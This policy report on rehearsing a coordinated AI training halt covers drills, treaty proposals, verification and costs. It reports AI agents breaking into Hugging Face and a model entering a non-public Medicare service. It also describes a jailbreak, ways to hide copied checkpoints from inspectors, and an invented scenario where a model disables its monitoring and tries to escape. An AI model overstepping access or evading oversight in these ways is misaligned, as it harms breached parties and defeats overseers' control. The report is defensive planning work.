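These benefits can carry over to a different kind of disaster. Emergency services in Linn County, Iowa, had repeatedly practised for an accident at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant. When the Cedar River flooded in June 2008, much the same people responded. The county's emergency director, Michael Goldberg, said the drills had made them feel readier and more comfortable in their roles, according to The Gazette. This is one official's opinion, but it is plausible. The drills could not have taught anyone about floods, so they must have helped mainly by making people familiar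 with their jobs and with one another.

A hard exercise can also discourage people from taking part in later ones. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study complained of organisers who expected a particular answer, did not tell participants what it was, and then criticised them for missing it. Some responders had become reluctant to take part. Governments could react in the same way, and an international secretariat usually cannot compel them to attend. The secretariat may prefer an easy exercise with 80 countries to a demanding one with 20, particularly if the absent countries are those with the weakest systems.

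This is a good argument for holding easy exercises as training, but not for treating the results as evidence of readiness, as IEA members did after the 1985 oil test. The incident managers wanted organisers to teach people what to do, let them practise slowly, and only then make the exercise faster and harder. An international programme could follow the same order, but it would have to reach the hard stage eventually.

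### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

Guards at American nuclear power plants also train for an emergency that almost never happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested them in "force-on-force" exercises since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A mock attacking team with laser weapons tries to reach enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown, and the guards try to stop it. The NRC defines the weapons and tactics a plant must be able to withstand.

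Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed their security tests, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long campaigned for stricter tests. By his account, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, which it did that summer. David Orrik, who led the test team, objected, and dissenting staff leaked their concerns to the press. The NRC then restored the exercises.

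The industry next proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. The NRC was about to agree when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to guard against conflicts of interest.

The table compares the early results with those for 2014 and 2025. The 2014 figures come from the trade magazine POWER, and the 2025 figures come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Both sets of figures also cover certain nuclear fuel facilities.

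| Period | Tested | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 | 47% |
| 2014 | 23 exercises | 1 | 4% |
| 2025 | 33 exercises | 2, plus 1 "marginal" | 6% |

Much of the improvement is probably real. The NRC assumed a larger attacking force after 2001. Lyman agrees that plants now perform much better, although he says 5% to 10% still fail each year. The annual numbers are too small to show a recent trend. Two failures in 33 exercises are consistent with a true failure rate between about 1% and 20%.

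The consequences of failure have been mild. When guards lost a mock attack, the NRC normally issued a "green" finding, the least serious of four grades. The plant had to enter the problem in its corrective action programme, where inspectors could follow it up. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections or an order to shut down, but the NRC issued no finding above green in 2025.

Even so, the industry wanted to drop the grades. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed to stop calling exercises "effective" or "ineffective" and to stop issuing a finding just because a plant had failed. They argued that time-outs and other artificial conditions could distort the result, and that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. Plants could write their own scenarios, but the NRC would choose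 the targets and attack routes and would have to approve each scenario. The staff also planned to evaluate an industry-designed scoring system that would limit how difficult a scenario could be.

The staff acknowledged that people might see these changes as reducing plants' accountability and the NRC's independence. They also wanted two exercises in each inspection, because a single one might end quickly or test only one line of attack. Fewer exercises make a clean record easier to achieve. If mock attackers win 6% of the time, the guards would win every exercise in about 13% of years with 33 exercises a year, but in about 33% of years with 18.

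The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that in April the commissioners approved the new approach to results and scenarios but kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection for the current three-year cycle. They also decided that the NRC would then only observe an exercise run by the plant, which goes further than the staff had proposed and is close to what the industry had wanted before September 2001.

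The NRC (2026) said publicly that the revised process made better use of plants' resources and kept the agency's power to review and approve scenarios. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* called the future plant-run exercises a "stage-managed event". Outsiders may struggle to judge who is right, because NRC staff expected the annual report to Congress to stop giving formal results.

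### What helps

The mock attacks support having outsiders set the scenario. In the 1990s the NRC used intelligence to choose the attacks, and contractors from US special forces advised it. Plants that had prepared for the test still failed almost half the time. Self-assessment would probably have missed many of these weaknesses, much as countries overstated how ready their border posts were for Ebola.

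Outside evaluators need protection from the people they evaluate. The NRC's test team was independent of the plants, but its own superiors could cancel the programme. The 2005 law protected the exercises more firmly, and they continued despite disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic and a lapse in government funding in 2025. However, a law can more easily guarantee how often exercises take place than how difficult they are. The American law requires a realistic threat only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the degree of realism required is open to dispute.

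Regulators can also require exercises to vary. American nuclear plants hold separate exercises for accidents. The NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule* describes a two-year cycle in which federal evaluators also assess state, tribal and local governments. In 2011 the NRC required plants to include hostile attacks and other variations in their emergency drills. This makes it harder to repeat a familiar scenario, though the players may still know the date.

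No-notice tests easily solve that problem for simple tasks. The IAEA's unannounced test messages have exposed many unresponsive contact points, but the response rate still fell in 2024, so revealing a fault does not ensure that anyone corrects it. Full-scale exercises are harder to run without notice because they may disrupt real work or cause a false alarm.

Organisers can publish exercise results without revealing secrets. The NRC has published the number of failed exercises while withholding details that could help an attacker. The IAEA could similarly publish the distribution of reply times without naming countries. Exercise programmes could also follow American aviation in encouraging people to report faults they would otherwise hide. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems in confidence, and the regulator has promised not to use the reports to punish them.

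Tracking corrections is essential, but an agency can mark an action as complete when it has only rewritten a plan. The surest check is to test the same weakness again under different conditions. Donahue and Tuohy found that agencies rarely did this and often learned only in the next disaster that a correction had failed.

### Signs of a working programme

A high pass rate can come from good preparation or an easy test, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the scenario. Outsiders can learn more by following a programme over several rounds. They can often check attendance, dates and missed rounds even when the evaluations are secret.

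| Evidence | Working programme | Ritual programme |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Some participants fail, and organisers make the test harder when few do | Nearly everyone passes a similar test each time |
| Scenario | People who will not play choose it | Players approve it and leave out their weak points |
| Attendance | The people who would decide in a real emergency take part | Deputies without authority take their place |
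| Public reports | They give response times and failures | They give the number of participants and praise the event |
| Corrections | Each has an owner, a deadline and money, and a later exercise tests it | The same recommendation returns, or disappears without explanation |
| Missed rounds | Organisers set a new date and keep to it | The gap grows while the official schedule stays the same |

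## Proposals to halt AI training and what has been rehearsed so far

In a coordinated halt, several states would agree to stop specified AI training at about the same time. The halt would need a trigger and named authorities to decide on it. They would send orders to developers and data centres, whose staff would stop the training runs. Inspectors would have to confirm that the runs had stopped, and the parties would need rules for resuming. Researchers have proposed designs for all of these components, but only a few exist.

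### The main proposals

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed an early design that mostly left out governments. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify its competitors, which would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a serious obstacle, because rival companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. Competition law was also a problem for the oil companies in the 1976 sharing test.

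Other researchers wanted states to set the limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium that drew on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the technical measures governments would need for a halt.

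The institute's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more detailed. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Some existing models exceed the higher limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24.

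The draft would also ban clusters outside monitored sites if they are more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so even at full speed they would take two years to perform 10^24 calculations.

Most of the draft describes a standing ban that could last decades, but it also includes an emergency procedure. If a monitored training run shows worrying abilities or behaviour, a technical body can order the developer to pause the run until the body considers it safe to continue. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council above this body, and either could veto its decisions.

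This makes it easier to prevent a run than to interrupt one. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run in writing before it starts, so either country can block it. Once the run is under way, the host country could veto an order to pause it. Under the 1974 oil agreement, by contrast, emergency measures go ahead by default.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) concentrate on how to stop training. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines export controls, licences, a register of chips, and hardware that could shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

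The proposals differ on what should trigger a halt. Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on tests of what a model can do, which is more closely tied to the danger than computing is. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computing because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities, but say nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

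A computing limit is easier to check but needs frequent revision. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the limit could match one that needs nine times as much computing today. Their draft therefore lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

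| Component | What researchers propose | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A failed safety test or a run above a computing limit | Safety tests, but no publicly agreed result that would start a halt |
| Decision | A US–China council and a technical body | National authorities only |
| Orders | Each government stops developers in its territory | A US order that restricted access to two models |
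| Technical stop | Staff stop the run, or the hardware does | Developers can stop their own runs |
| Verification | Inspectors in data centres and a register of chips | Proposed only |
| Resumption | Approval by the technical body | Proposed only |

### AI exercises so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia discussing how they would respond to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. A second exercise that September, in San Francisco, simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA used both to develop a guide to sharing information voluntarily, which it published in January 2025. The exercises therefore covered the alert at the start of a response,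 and they simulated attacks on AI systems rather than dangerous training.

Research groups have played out more extreme scenarios. In the game Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and companies racing to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators' impressions are useful for finding weaknesses in a plan but are poor evidence of what real governments would do.

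The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The research organisation RAND has run exercises in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers. In one scenario, they faced major cyberattacks and had to work out whether a state or an AI outside human control was responsible. The same question would come up before a halt, because stopping training makes little sense as a response to an ordinary foreign attack.

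AI companies have also promised drills. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 included pausing training among the incidents for which the company would run exercises. Both documents describe plans without reporting results, so they do not show how quickly either company could stop a training run.

None of these exercises rehearsed an international halt. Players in a game can agree to stop developing AI, but nobody then has to draft an order, deliver it to a data centre at night or check that the chips have stopped training. Governments may have held other exercises in secret.

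### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A real order tested part of the process in the United States. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department told the company to bar all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

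Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says this happened within hours, while Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says it happened a day later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown as complete almost exactly 24 hours after the letter arrived, so it cannot have taken much longer than a day.

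The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably relied on its export regulations, which let it send a company a letter that takes effect immediately. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic complied with the order, although it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

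Anthropic complied, although it disputed the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. A government can require a company to obey first and argue later. Rival states have no such authority over each other, so they would need to agree beforehand on what evidence is enough to justify a halt.

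On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for these users. Commerce lifted the order's remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

The terms for resuming were vague. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define the criteria. Customers had no say in either decision. The think tank Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned a voluntary framework for advanced models into a licensing system in practice. The government had still not published that framework in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it, and outsiders did not know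 which models it covered.

### Why stopping training is different

Customers notice when a company withdraws a model, but few outsiders would know whether training inside a data centre had stopped. Electricity use may not reveal much, since a company can switch the same chips from training a new model to running existing ones for customers. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips so that they could tell the difference.

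By Anthropic's account, the June order concerned access to two finished models and did not affect its others. The order as described did not require Anthropic to stop training a successor, although losing access may have hindered foreign researchers. Competitors did not have to stop anything either. A company that obeys an order to halt training has to trust that its rivals, including those in other countries, are doing the same.

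Developers can usually stop a run without losing much work, because they regularly save copies of the partly trained model. This makes a halt order easier to obey, but someone could also secretly copy the saved model to another data centre and continue training there. Inspectors would have to account for the copies as well as the chips.

A halt might still require withdrawing access to a model, as happened in June. Scher and colleagues point out that if a finished model is already dangerous to use, governments must control its use as well as further training. In June, one American company cut off access within about a day.

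An exercise could have revealed beforehand that Anthropic was unable to block only foreign nationals. Chatham House notes that the ban also covered cyber defenders working for international partners. A halt on training runs above a certain number of FLOP could have the same problem if data centre operators did not know how much computation their customers' runs had used.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

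An international halt would also need a way for governments to warn each other. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that export controls on chips were not part of the talks. Less than a week later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue.

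The US and Chinese announcements used different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese government on "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so an official unfamiliar with the agreement could think the channel covers much less than it does.

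A channel had support outside government. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a simple but formal system for reporting incidents as relatively achievable. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two countries go further and discuss the pace of development. In September, the two countries announced a way to exchange warnings and views, without any commitment to slow or stop training.

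Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

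It is not publicly known whether the two governments have tested the channel, even with a simple message. Like the IAEA's communications checks, such a test would show only whether someone answers.

The channel also leaves out every other country. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. A warning from Washington to Beijing would not have reached Australia.

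## An exercise programme for a coordinated AI training halt

Governments could rehearse a halt in six steps, starting with an unannounced phone call and ending with a full-scale exercise in several countries. Nobody appears to have published a complete programme of this kind, so the steps, pass criteria and scenario below are new, modelled on the oil, nuclear and health exercises. Ideas from published proposals appear with their source.

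| Step | Players | How often | To pass | Failure it should find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-notice contact check | Duty offices of governments, developers and data centre operators | Every three months, at random hours | Every office replies in time and can reach someone with authority to act | Dead numbers, empty desks, duty officers with nobody to call |
| Timed data request | National authorities, developers, cloud companies | Twice a year | The figures are complete and match a spot check | Authorities do not know which large runs are under way |
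| Tabletop on the trigger and the decision | The officials who would really decide, with technical advisers | Yearly | Players reach a decision in time and name the law behind it | Two bodies each expect the other to decide |
| Dry run of domestic orders | Ministries, government lawyers, companies | Yearly | A lawful order reaches each site, and staff there can say which jobs it covers | Missing legal powers, unworkable wording |
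| Live stop | One developer, its data centre operator, outside inspectors | Yearly for each large developer | The run stops, inspectors confirm it, and the run resumes intact | Staff cannot stop cleanly, or outsiders cannot tell whether they have |
| Full-scale exercise | All of the above, in several states | Every two or three years | Players complete every stage without help from the organisers | Faults in handovers, night shifts and public statements |

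States would keep repeating the easier early steps after moving on to harder ones, because staff and phone numbers change. Each step would also need a timeliness target, the maximum time allowed for one part of the response.

No agreement to halt training exists, so officials would have to rehearse a procedure invented for the exercise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty is missing. But under almost any agreement, states would have to contact one another, know where the large training runs are and have the power to stop them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also warns that without preparation, an international halt might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

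The objection is stronger against the tabletop exercise, because officials could become attached to a decision rule that nobody has negotiated. Organisers could avoid this by playing the same crisis twice under different rules. In one round, either of two countries could veto a halt. In the other, the halt would go ahead unless members voted to stop it, as emergency measures do under the 1974 oil agreement.

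### Contacts and data

A contact check for a halt should go further than the IAEA's communications checks by requiring the duty officer to restate the warning in their own words and get a senior official on the phone. Restating the warning would be useful between Washington and Beijing, which use different terms for the incidents their new channel covers.

Developers need contact points too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an AI project appoint a single person to carry out any pause that technical staff request. Exercise organisers could call at three in the morning to check whether that person has a deputy.

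For the data request, each national authority would ask companies to list their large clusters and the training runs on them, then visit one site to check the answer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies share limited data of this kind about data centres and large cloud jobs. It also proposes a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from only six companies.

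The data would go out of date quickly. An authority can estimate the size of a run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 calculations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 a second if it achieved 40% of its full speed. It would pass the limit of 10^24 calculations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about seven hours, so a monthly list could miss the run completely.

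### Decisions and orders

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations for AI companies, compute providers and government agencies, so that staff remember what to do. A tabletop exercise on a training halt should also test whether participants agree on what to do. Before receiving any scenario information, each government's delegation would write down what evidence would justify a halt, who in its government could order one, and under which law. The organisers would then give each delegation different parts of the scenario's evidence.

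Companies could supply realistic material for the injects. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces who controls each part of a system and how that control could fail. The paper suggests that companies share the resulting accident scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises.

Existing law leaves many questions for the players to settle. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume.

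In the dry run, ministries would draft and deliver orders clearly marked as an exercise. Companies would identify the jobs they would stop, but leave them running. American officials could practise the procedure in the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and confirm that it had obeyed. Government inspectors would then check its compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

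A dry run would soon expose gaps in this bill. It lists powers to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, but does not mention training. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which could leave out a model still in training. The Secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during structured testing would not count, so a failed safety test could not trigger an order. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but would not have to practise doing it.

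### How a live stop would work

In a live stop, a developer would halt a real training run for a few hours while outsiders watched. Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes a batch of data, and software measures its errors and adjusts the weights. Staff can stop cleanly at the end of a cycle after saving a checkpoint, which contains everything needed to continue, including the weights, the running averages that guide the next adjustments, the run's position in the data and the settings of the random number generators.

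Saving a checkpoint need not take long. A model with 1 trillion weights, at 12 bytes for each weight and its running averages, would have a 12-terabyte checkpoint. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in two minutes.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is harder to stop. Many copies of the model may be halfway through tasks, writing and running code, and staff have to end or save each attempt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded in July 2026 after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.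 In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold.

This is the closest real precedent for a live stop, but OpenAI chose to pause and did not mention any outside check that training had stopped. It also did not publish how long stopping and restarting took.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule that a live stop could test. Its monitoring system alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) later described the pause as automatic and reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool. An unannounced test alert would show whether a run stops when nobody resolves the alert.

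Once the run has stopped, operators can idle the chips or switch them off. Idle chips restart quickly, but they could also quickly start other work. Switching them off makes the stop easier to verify, though some machines may fail to come back on. With cooling, 100,000 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, so operators would have to reduce the load gradually and warn the electricity company. An exercise could idle most of the cluster and switch off one part.

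#### Showing that work has stopped and has not moved

Inspectors could start with electricity meters. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes devices that infer the type of work from limited data such as power draw, without sending sensitive information outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that readings for a whole data centre are little use if other power-hungry work is running there. The first live stops should therefore use a separately metered building that runs nothing but AI training.

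People would have to do much of the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. These limits matter less for a six-hour stop than for a halt lasting months.

Inspectors could also take a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint when the run stops and compare it with a second one taken before the restart. A match would show that nobody had changed the file, though someone could still have copied it. The 12-terabyte checkpoint could leave the building in 16 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor outgoing traffic from before the stop, and look for jobs that started or grew at the developer's other sites.

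They can only do this at sites they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which are harder to find. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still help locate them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. These messages and logs might reveal a plan to move a training run, but few companies would open them to a rival country's inspectors for a drill.

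Drills could also teach companies how to cheat, since anyone who watches inspectors for six hours learns what they do not check. IFP proposes a contest to find ways to cheat, in which teams would run real AI work on small clusters, each using less than a megawatt, and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team had broken one, and inspectors would learn the methods too.

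This is a good reason to hold the contest before the first live stop, but it does not remove the risk. Organisers should vary the checks and keep some secret. Perez warns that AI agents may themselves circumvent attempts to stop them, so developers should also keep detailed records of the drills out of their models' training data.

#### Resuming

The restart should need its own approval, so that the exercise tests who can give it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that technical teams present a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, to the project's board before resuming after a pause. A short mock version would do for a drill. Staff would then load the checkpoint, run a few cycles and compare the model's errors with those recorded before the stop. Small differences are normal, because thousands of chips working together do not always add numbers in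 the same order.

### What a live stop would cost

The main cost is idle chip time. The estimates below are for a cluster of 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and exclude inspectors, extra staff time and product delays.

| Event | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour stop | 100,000 × $2 × 6 | $1.2 million |
| Two more hours for a slow restart | 100,000 × $2 × 2 | $400,000 |
| Repeating 15 minutes of work after a stop without a fresh checkpoint | 100,000 × $2 × 0.25 | $50,000 |
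| Two-week stop, for comparison | 100,000 × $2 × 336 | $67.2 million |

At this price the cluster costs about $1.75 billion a year, so one six-hour stop would cost less than 0.1% of that. A developer could recover some of the money by using the chips to serve customers during the stop, but inspectors would then have to distinguish that work from training. They would have to do the same in a real halt that let existing services continue, so later drills should test this.

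Companies would still bear the cost, and a company that stopped alone would fall slightly behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Some companies may also see no need to practise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Governments could pay for the idle time, which would be cheap for emergency planning, or require all large developers to stop for the same six hours.

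A short planned stop is weak evidence of how companies would handle a long, unwelcome one. Staff know the chips will be running again by evening, and no investor or customer has time to object. Organisers could add some pressure by choosing the hour at random, or by extending the stop to 12 hours without warning, at an extra cost of $1.2 million, but they could not reproduce the pressure of a halt with no end date. Governments would learn more about that pressure by asking companies for a timed after-action report whenever they pause training for real.

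A failed exercise would be more informative than a successful one. If a developer cannot stop training, prove that it has stopped and then restart, even when conditions are favourable, it would almost certainly do worse in an emergency.

### A 36-hour scenario

In this invented full-scale exercise, a developer called Alder is based in State A and its rival, Birch, is based in State B. Both rent chips from Cedar, a data centre company in State C. Players know the month of the exercise but not the day. For the purposes of the exercise, the states have agreed that a halt bans training runs above 10^24 calculations. Each developer stops one real run from hour 10 to hour 16, and everything else happens on paper.

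| Hour | Inject | What players have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 1 a.m. in State A, Alder's monitors report that a model in training has disabled some of its monitoring and connected to Cedar's data centre | Alder decides whether to pause the run and whom to tell |
| 1 | State C's duty officer does not answer, on the organisers' instructions | State A finds another way to warn State C |
| 3 | Birch reports similar behaviour in one of its own models | State B decides whether to pass on an unconfirmed warning |
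| 5 | Birch discovers that a scheduled test caused its alert | State B withdraws the false alarm without casting doubt on Alder's report |
| 6 | Alder's logs turn out to have a two-hour gap. Experts in State A see an attempted escape, while those in State B see a software fault | The states decide whether disputed evidence justifies a halt |
| 9 | The time for a decision runs out | Ministries issue their orders |
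| 10 | Birch stops one run but contests the order for another, which it says has used only 9 × 10^23 calculations | State B decides whether the run must stop during the appeal |
| 13 | A Birch building that should be idle is using 40% of its normal electricity. Birch says it is serving customers | Inspectors find out whether this is true |
| 16 | The real runs restart and new shifts take over | Staff hand over the unresolved disputes |
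| 19 | Posts on a simulated social media site claim that State B is still training in secret | The states agree on a public statement |
| 23 | An Alder employee reports that someone copied a checkpoint to Cedar | State C finds the copy and secures it |
| 28 | Alder says it has fixed the fault and asks to resume | Technical advisers judge its safety case |
| 32 | State A wants to approve the request and State B does not | The states apply their rules for resuming |
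| 36 | The exercise ends | Players hand in their logs before comparing accounts |

Birch's appeal tests whether officials understand how quickly the contested run could pass the limit. If the run performs 4 × 10^19 calculations a second, it will pass the limit in about 42 minutes, so the order would be useless if training could continue during a two-day review.

The players might reasonably decide at hour 9 that the evidence is too weak to justify a halt. The organisers would then impose one so that the rest of the exercise could continue. Evaluators should judge whether the players followed their own rules, and not mark them down for declining to halt.

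Only the organisers would know what had really happened to Alder's model, and State A's authorities would have to work from logs with a gap in them. The organisers would also need a code word for real emergencies and would have to label every message as part of the exercise. Even then, somebody might mistake a message for real news, as German media did during the nuclear exercise in 2001.

### What could begin without a treaty

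The United States and China could send test messages over their new channel at random hours. Other governments could begin with the developers and data centres on their territory. Each government could also carry out the data request and the dry run at home, although it might have to rely on companies to cooperate where it lacks legal powers.

Some of the technical work could also start. AI Futures Project recommends that the US government and companies test limits on AI development now, so that effective versions are "ready to go on a moment's notice". If that goes too far, the group suggests testing only the means of verification. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspections or controls at data centres, but consider controls built into chips far from ready. Early live stops should therefore rely on inspectors and meters.

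IFP also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start by exchanging observers at a contest on small clusters that hold no valuable models. This would expose fewer secrets than a visit to a leading developer.

A single developer could hold the first live stop voluntarily, which would avoid the competition-law problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Perez reports that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. Such evaluators could choose the hour of the stop, watch the training run halt and restart, and publish how long each stage took.

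## Measuring how fast a halt could be carried out

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt AI development on demand. "On demand" could mean within minutes or within weeks. Exercises could measure how long a halt takes, but only if all parties start and stop their clocks at the same events.

### Seven intervals

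| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A log records the first sign of danger | Someone at the developer recognises it as a possible reason to halt |
| Notify | That person recognises it | The warning reaches the last government that needs it |
| Acknowledge | The warning arrives | An official with authority to act has understood it |
| Decide | The official has understood it | Authorised officials sign a decision to halt or not to halt |
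| Order | They sign | The last data centre receives a lawful order |
| Stop | The order arrives | The last run covered by the order makes its final change to a model's weights |
| Verify | Training stops | Inspectors confirm that it has stopped at every site |

Each interval begins where the previous one ends, so every delay is counted. The "stop" interval ends when training ends rather than when the chips are off, because operators have to switch off a large site's chips gradually. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site, at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

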